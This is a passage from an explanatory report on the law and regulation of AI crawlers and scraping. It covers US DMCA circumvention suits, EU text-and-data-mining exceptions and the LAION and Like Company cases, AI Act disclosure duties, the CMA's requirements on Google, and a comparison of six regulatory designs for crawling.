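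Google brought a similar suit against SerpApi over the same barrier in December 2025, but Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed it on 20 July 2026. She ruled that Google, which owns little of the material in its search results, had not plausibly shown that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed* explains that she permanently dismissed the claims over results that contain nothing copyrighted, but let Google try again over items such as licensed images.

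Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the revised complaint on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until 30 November to amend it again, after which the dismissal would become final. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

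The two courts differ less than their results suggest, because Reddit described licence terms that required its partners to protect its content, whereas Google said only that it had licences. Internet Cases concludes that companies should document who may access their data and who may put up barriers around it.

Search Engine Journal is more pessimistic about Google's defeat, warning that most websites' bot defences protect revenue rather than copyrighted works. This is a problem for sites that list prices or flight times, because facts can't be copyrighted. A newspaper is in a stronger position than Google because it usually owns its articles and can authorise its own barrier. Replacing a robots.txt rule with a challenge page like Anubis stops some crawlers and may give the newspaper a legal claim against those that get past it. The ruling in Reddit's case allows such a claim to proceed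 but doesn't yet show that it can succeed.

The possible damages make this route attractive to plaintiffs. A court can award $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention without proof of loss. AI CERTs reports that SerpApi put its hypothetical exposure in Google's case at $7 trillion, which would mean 2.8 billion acts at the top rate. SerpApi used the figure to argue that Google was stretching the law too far. Goldman reacted similarly to Ziff Davis's claim and thought that using the DMCA against scraping felt "overreaching".

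### What EU copyright law allows without permission

The European Union approaches copying from the other direction. Its 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works for text and data mining without asking, under two exceptions:

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any text and data mining |
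| Access | Lawful | Lawful |
| Can the owner refuse? | No | Yes, by reserving its rights |

An Article 4 reservation for content on the public web must be machine-readable. An owner that reserves its rights properly can sue a commercial developer for copying its pages, and the developer cannot rely on the exception. Neither article covers the cost of serving those pages.

German courts have examined the reservation most closely, in a case that the photographer Robert Kneschke brought against LAION. LAION, a non-profit, had built a free collection of 5.85 billion image-description pairs for training AI models. It had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock photo agency whose website prohibited automated downloading, as Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains. The prohibition was written in ordinary English.

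The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 because Article 3 covered its research. The court nevertheless considered the English text machine-readable, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2024). On 10 December 2025, the Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION but found that the text was not machine-readable. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that the court applied Article 4 as well as Article 3, because natural-language wording did not meet the standard for machine readability in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

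The disagreement is about what a machine must be able to do with a reservation. Any computer can load English text, but according to Garrigues, the appeal court wanted a reservation that software could reliably find, interpret and apply. The agency's terms banned bots but did not mention data mining, so a program would have had to work out that the ban included it.

That demand was fair in 2021, but it is weaker now that language models can read terms of use. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would decide the same way about copying in 2025. It would also be awkward for an AI company to argue that its software could not understand an English sentence. The company's best reply is that running a language model over every website's terms costs far more than reading a short file, and that the model may still misread them.

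Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the court did not decide whether training a generative model on the collection would be lawful. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is now reviewing the case. Even if it finds the reservation valid, LAION could still win under Article 3, because owners cannot opt out of that article's research exception.

### The first AI case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on these questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, one of its advisers, published an opinion in *Like Company v Google* on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to, and they have not set a date for their judgment.

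Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to write the chatbot's answers. It relies on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. In his opinion on the case, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) considered the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles. He discussed them anyway but warned that some of his views on them were provisional.

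Szpunar thinks Article 4 generally permits training on protected works. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers still may not use obviously illegal sources, get around technical protection or ignore a valid reservation. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to make a reservation, including a rule for Google-Extended. Terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can interpret them reliably. If the court agrees, robots.txt could determine whether copying is legal in Europe, although American law treats it as a mere notice.

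An owner should still use robots.txt rather than rely on terms of use, since the file is safer under both the Hamburg appeal ruling and Szpunar's test. The owner should also refuse data mining in general terms where the format allows it, because a list that names only GPTBot lets other companies argue that the owner reserved no rights against them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises two ways a chatbot could infringe the publisher's right when it retrieves an article for a live answer. It might get past an effective barrier such as a paywall, or its answer might reproduce the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, though anyone is free to repeat the facts.

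The publisher's own example shows that this may offer little protection. An article on its site reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and objections from critics, neither of which was in the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar thought the answer probably did not infringe. A chatbot can draw visitors away from a publisher with an accurate summary, or damage its reputation with an invented one, without copying the article's wording.

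Szpunar did reject Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open agree to this use. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found. The British CMA, as noted earlier, found nearly the opposite, and a right to refuse is worth less to publishers that cannot afford to use it.

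### A volunteer site with a $5,000 bill

Suppose volunteers in California run a reference site about birds. In one month, an AI company's crawler downloads about 71 terabytes from it, although robots.txt disallows the crawler. At seven cents a gigabyte, the bill is $5,000. The crawler uses its real name, and the site stays online throughout. The volunteers who wrote the articles own the copyright in them and let anyone reuse them with credit.

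| Claim | What the site would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass | The crawler impaired the server or threatened to | The site kept working |
| Computer access | Entry without authorization and a $5,000 loss | The pages are public |
| Contract | The company agreed to the terms and its breach caused the bill | The crawler never accepted anything |
| Copyright | Ownership, registration and unlawful copying | The volunteers own the articles, under a free licence |
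| Circumvention | The crawler got past a real barrier | The site had only robots.txt |

Trespass and contract are the most suitable claims because they could cover the cost of the bandwidth. The bandwidth bill shows that the site lost money, but after Intel v. Hamidi a judge may not treat that loss as harm to the server. The contract claim would be stronger if the site's volunteers had written to the company in the first week and its crawler had continued anyway.

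A $5,000 claim would be too small for an ordinary lawsuit, even if it were a good one. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs 100 hours to get past the company's first attempt to have the case dismissed, the volunteers spend $40,000. Each side in the United States normally pays its own lawyers, so the volunteers would lose $35,000 even if they won the full amount. With a 50% chance of winning, they would need a potential award of $80,000 to break even on average.

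Small claims court is cheaper. In California, it hears claims of up to $6,250 from organisations, without lawyers. If preparing the case takes 20 hours at $40 an hour and the filing fee is $75, the total cost is $875, so a $5,000 claim is worth bringing if the chance of winning is above 17.5%. But the volunteers could not bring the copyright claim there, and the court would not normally order the crawler to stop. The defendant would also have to be within a California court's jurisdiction.

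If the site used a challenge page and the volunteers proved that the company had bypassed it 100 times, the DMCA would allow between $20,000 and $250,000 in damages, and the judge could order the company to pay the volunteers' legal fees. The volunteers would need to show that contributors had authorised the barrier, which the site could arrange by adding a sentence to its contributor terms. The company might still argue that the free licence entitled it to copy the articles.

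If the crawler had hidden behind thousands of household IP addresses, as many do, the volunteers would first have to find someone to sue. Each address would lead to an internet provider and then to a customer who may know nothing about the crawler.

The volunteers should start by sending the company a letter with the logs and the bill. Read the Docs recovered a bill of about this size just by complaining, and the letter takes perhaps an hour to write. If the crawler comes back, the letter also proves that the company knew it did not have permission.

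## Writing public rules for crawling

The volunteers with the bird site can send a letter only because the crawler gave its real name, and the crawler's operator is free to ignore them. Legislators can change this by requiring crawlers to identify themselves and fining operators that ignore robots.txt. Identification would also make those operators more likely to be blocked, sued or publicly shamed. Legislators must decide who bears the duty, because the scraper that overloads a site, the company that trains a model on its pages and the company whose assistant summarises them may be three different businesses.

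### The EU's duty on model developers

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on the EU market. Article 53 requires each company to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rights reservations. The company must also publish a summary of its training content. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

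A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Its signatories promise to use crawlers that respect robots.txt, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the signatories in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. The Act still applies to both, so they have to show in some other way that they respect reservations.

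The promise narrowed during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covered every later version of the robots.txt standard. The final code covers a later version only if the IETF shows that AI companies and content providers can implement it. If AIPREF passes that test and becomes part of the standard, signatories may have to follow its preferences too.

The Commission has not settled which other opt-out formats developers must obey. Wolters Kluwer names four candidates, including the TDM Reservation Protocol and C2PA, a format for labelling media files. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, the Commission plans to agree on a list with rightholders and AI companies, publish it, and review it at least every two years. In July 2026, the Commission told Parliament that this work was still under way. In October, Creative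 Commons, the non-profit behind the free licences of the same name, complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was still no agreed standard. Project DisCo, a technology industry blog, argues that EU law deliberately left the choice of format to the market. But until there is a list, a publisher that relies on anything except robots.txt can't be sure a developer will look for it.

The Commission is also studying a central registry that would identify works by their digital fingerprints. An illustrator who can't edit robots.txt on her portfolio platform could register her pictures in it, and developers could then recognise copies on other sites. The registry would suit newspapers less well, because they would have to register each article before a crawler reached it.

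### Crawling that the duty misses

Article 53 does not apply to a scraper that only sells pages. But the promise signatories make under the code also covers crawlers that others run for them, so they can't escape it by hiring a scraper. Ready-made collections are harder to police. The developer must still respect copyright, but the seller may have kept no record of what each site's robots.txt said on the day it took the pages.

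The robots.txt promise covers crawling for training, not fetching pages at a user's request, so OpenAI can keep it while ChatGPT-User loads pages that robots.txt disallows. Copyright law may still restrict how those pages are used, since Szpunar regards a chatbot's live retrieval of news articles as an online use of a press publication. The Commission plans to examine whether current law deals adequately with answers that replace visits to news sites. Article 53 does not limit how fast a crawler may request pages.

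European privacy law could close part of the gap, because it applies to anyone who collects personal data, including scrapers. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The board wants developers to avoid sites that refuse scraping through robots.txt or a puzzle that visitors must solve. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. Such guidelines would help a discussion forum more than the bird site, whose pages contain little personal data.

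### What developers must disclose

In the training summary that the AI Act requires, developers must name their crawlers and state what kinds of content the crawlers collected and when. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized developers need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

A large developer that scraped ten million domains would therefore list one million of them, and a small developer with the same collection would list 1,000. The owner of a site that isn't on the list can't tell whether the developer never visited or didn't have to list it. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that developers answer questions about particular domains. The crawler names may be more useful to small sites, which can add them to robots.txt, although only after the first collection.

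Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the data and whether they bought or licensed any of it. They don't have to list websites. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate, would instead let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work demand the relevant training records. The owner of a small site could then find out whether their work was used, but would have to start a legal procedure to do so.

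Britain's House of Lords voted for a much broader duty in January 2025. Its amendments to a data bill would have required crawler operators to publish each crawler's name and purpose, the company responsible for it, a contact for complaints, and the companies that received the data. Third-party scrapers would have had to name their customers, whom websites can't identify from their logs. The House of Commons removed the amendments.

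The technology trade group CCIA, whose members include Google, objects that detailed disclosure of training data is expensive and gives away commercial secrets. This is a fair objection to publishing a complete list of sources, which might show rivals how a developer chose its data, but it has little force against naming a crawler or giving an address where someone answers complaints. Read the Docs needed such an address when its email to Facebook bounced.

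### Google's duties in the United Kingdom

The CMA, Britain's competition authority, has regulated AI answers more directly, but only for Google. It can impose rules on companies it designates as having "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital market, and it gave Google that status in search in October 2025. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers exclude pages collected for search from its AI answers and AI training, including fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that has already been trained. Google may not rank publishers lower in ordinary search results for doing so.

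Google must also attribute content accurately and give publishers data on how people engage with their pages in AI features. This data could help a publisher estimate b, the benefit of appearing in answers.

The main duties took effect in early December 2026, six months after the decision, and Google has until March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page. The CMA did not require separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, or for training and live answers within search. Google also doesn't have to remove pages that its models have already learned from.

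Publishers worry most about copies of their pages. Google may not get around a refusal by, for example, paying a third party to crawl the site, but it may use open datasets that contain the same pages, because, the CMA reasons, anyone can use them. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, wants the exception limited to datasets whose makers followed UK copyright law. Movement for an Open Web points out that the CMA itself identified five ways Google gathers content, and crawling is only one. For now, a publisher that wants to keep new articles out of Google's models should also refuse CCBot.

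The CMA will check compliance mainly through reports that Google writes, every six months in the first year and normally once a year after that. In January it had proposed an independent audit, including tests of whether refused pages still appeared, but its final decision made the audit optional. The audit would have been most useful for training, because publishers can test AI answers themselves, as Zyppy did, but have no equivalent test for training.

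Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are too prominent for them to leave, however good the controls are. The CMA says it may bring forward measures on a "fair exchange of value" if the new controls don't improve publishers' bargaining position.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a competition investigation into the same practice in December 2025 and had not announced a decision by the end of October 2026. Over the summer it sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out, with answers due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). It asked whether publishers planned to use the opt-out and which commercial factors would influence them (The News International, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*). The answers may help explain why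 hardly any sites have used the opt-out.

On 29 October, five French publishing and digital marketing groups announced an EU complaint against Google over AI Overviews. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge the evidence.

Fines in such cases can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million in a separate case about how its search engine treats Google's own services. That decision did not cover AI Overviews. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the fine at 0.13% of the revenue of Google's parent company, so the 10% limit would be about €35 billion.

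### Six designs compared

The existing rules mostly deal with copying and disclosure, and a legislator who is also concerned about server load has more options.

| Design | Who pays for the load | Can outsiders see a breach? | What small sites gain | What research and archives lose | Effect on large AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory identification | The site | Rarely, if a crawler imitates a person | Someone to block or complain to | Anonymity | Small |
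| Binding opt-out | The site, for crawlers it admits | Yes, for named crawlers | A refusal with legal force | Sites that refuse everyone | Helps those that sites admit by name |
| Permission in advance | The site, unless the permit sets a fee | Yes, for named crawlers | Protection without a robots.txt file | Most sites, unless exempt | Entrenches them |
| Compulsory licence or levy | AI companies, if the money reaches sites | In company accounts | A small payment | Little, if exempt | Depends on how the fee is set |
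| Liability for excessive load | The crawler's operator | Yes, if the owner can trace it | Repayment of costs | Little, below the limit | Small |
| Separate crawlers | The site, and probably more than now | Fetches yes, later use no | A finer choice | Little | Weakens Google |

### Identification and liability for load

Honest operators could easily comply with a rule requiring crawlers to identify themselves, since they can publish their crawlers' IP addresses or sign their requests. The rule would also make every other rule easier to enforce. But scrapers that already hide by routing traffic through home internet connections would probably ignore this rule too.

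A regulator would have more success with the scraper's customers, because large AI developers are few and easy to find. If the law required them to record which crawler collected each dataset and which robots.txt rules were in place at the time, an auditor could ask for those records. A supplier that couldn't provide them would lose business, even if it operated outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

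Some anonymous crawling deserves protection. A journalist checking whether a shop charges some customers more may not want to announce the investigation. Creative Commons supports identification with safeguards for privacy and the public interest. A rule requiring crawlers to identify themselves could exempt anyone who sends a site no more than one request every ten seconds. At that rate, a student could collect 5,000 pages in about 14 hours. The limit would have to apply to each operator rather than each address, because otherwise a scraper with 10,000 addresses could send 1,000 requests a second without identifying itself.

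Of the six designs, only liability for excessive load makes a crawler's operator pay for the requests it chooses to send. American trespass law probably doesn't count bandwidth and staff time as harm if the server keeps working. A statute could count them, and the bird site could then recover its $5,000.

Liability deters crawler operators only if site owners can trace them often enough. If owners trace the operator one time in five and courts award only the actual costs, an operator that causes $5,000 of costs pays $1,000 on average. A court would have to award five times as much as the damage, or $25,000, to make the operator bear the full cost on average. If owners trace the operator one time in a hundred, the award would have to be $500,000, which few judges would think fair for $5,000 of damage.

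Bad software added to the costs at kernel.org and Read the Docs, and crawler operators could reasonably object to paying for that share. A fixed charge for each request above a published limit would avoid most of that argument and give both sides a reason to reduce waste. Small sites would also need a cheap tribunal to hear their claims.

### Binding opt-out or permission in advance

A law making opt-outs binding would turn a request in robots.txt into a duty. Site owners already know the format, crawlers already read it, and server logs show breaches by named crawlers. The law would also prevent companies from dropping their voluntary promises. OpenAI has already dropped its promise about ChatGPT-User, and it could do the same with the training opt-out that it, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic now support. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) warns that the four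 companies' announcements left out important context about ongoing standards work and policy debates.

Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* argues that giving robots.txt legal force would create "accidental monopolies". Zyte sells scraping services, but the concern is reasonable. Many robots.txt files allow Googlebot by name and disallow every crawler they don't list. If those files were legally binding, a new search engine would break the law by crawling the site, even if the owner had only meant to stop AI training. Legislators could reduce this risk by making only refusals of particular uses, such as AI training, binding, and by exempting archives and research from them.

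An opt-out still treats silence as consent. DMG Media wants Google to obtain permission first, as websites must when they rely on consent to use people's personal data. This would protect an owner who has never heard of robots.txt and put the work on the company that wants the pages. It also fits Google's case, where the CMA describes publishers' agreement as "compelled consent", a description that Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, a group of academics, supports.

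Requiring permission in advance is much harder across the whole web. If a developer wanted pages from ten million sites and spent one minute on each request, it would need about 167,000 hours, which would cost $6.7 million at $40 an hour. Unlike OpenAI, a university could not afford that. Many owners would never reply, and established developers would keep the pages they collected before the rule. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), which Meta funded, favors the EU's opt-out for similar reasons and adds that restrictive countries may end up without models that understand their own language and culture. Biga acknowledges that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners.

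### The cost of separate crawlers

If Google used separate crawlers for search and AI, a site could refuse the AI crawler, or charge it through a tool such as pay per crawl, and still keep its search listings. Google told the CMA that a second crawler would cost it more than £150 million a year.

The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement*, its January consultation paper, also estimated the cost to everyone else. It assumed that the second crawler would fetch 30% of Google's index each month. The index holds about 100 million gigabytes, so at 12 cents a gigabyte the extra bandwidth would cost

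100,000,000 × 0.3 × 12 × $0.12 = $43 million a year

The CMA converted this to pounds and averaged it over five years, with no cost in the first, to get about £25 million a year. Its upper figure of £50 million assumes twice as much data. The cost per site is tiny. If the index contains 200 billion pages, a site with 10,000 of them would pay about $2 a year for bandwidth, though pages that the server has to build would cost more.

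Cloudflare replied that the load would fall, because owners could refuse the AI crawler. But the load would fall only if Googlebot now makes extra requests for AI. In the data the CMA saw, Googlebot crawled about as much in mid-2025 as before AI Overviews spread, so there may be few extra requests to refuse.

Separation also wouldn't remove the need to trust Google. Its search crawler would still collect pages, and only someone with access to Google's systems could check that they never reached an AI model. The CMA preferred better controls for this reason and because they cost less. Its reasoning is sound when it comes to training, but without separation publishers can't use their own tools to sell AI access separately.

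### Compulsory licences and levies

A compulsory licence lets developers use pages without asking, in return for a fee set by the state or a collecting body. An Indian government committee proposed one for AI training in December 2025. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, and owners could not refuse. The legal scholars Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen urged the CMA to consider mandatory licensing, arguing that a right to refuse does little for a publisher that depends on Google. They think unequal bargaining power has undermined the EU's press publishers' right, for example.

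Such a licence would give small sites and start-ups the same advantages as a voluntary collective with a fee tied to revenue. But owners would lose the power to refuse, which matters to a newspaper with exclusive articles and to an artist who objects to AI training at any price. A developer that has paid for everything also has no reason to crawl less, but the law could require it to use a bulk copy wherever a site offers one.

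Creative Commons instead proposes a levy that would go into a general fund for open information, with no individual right to payment. The fund could support Wikimedia and public archives, whose free licences leave them little to sell. This approach would also avoid the cost of working out whose page contributed to which answer.

Dividing a levy among all websites would achieve much less. If AI companies earned €20 billion a year in the EU and paid 1% of it, the levy would raise €200 million a year. Ten million sites would each receive €20, roughly the estimated cost of PatronView's bandwidth and processor time for one week.
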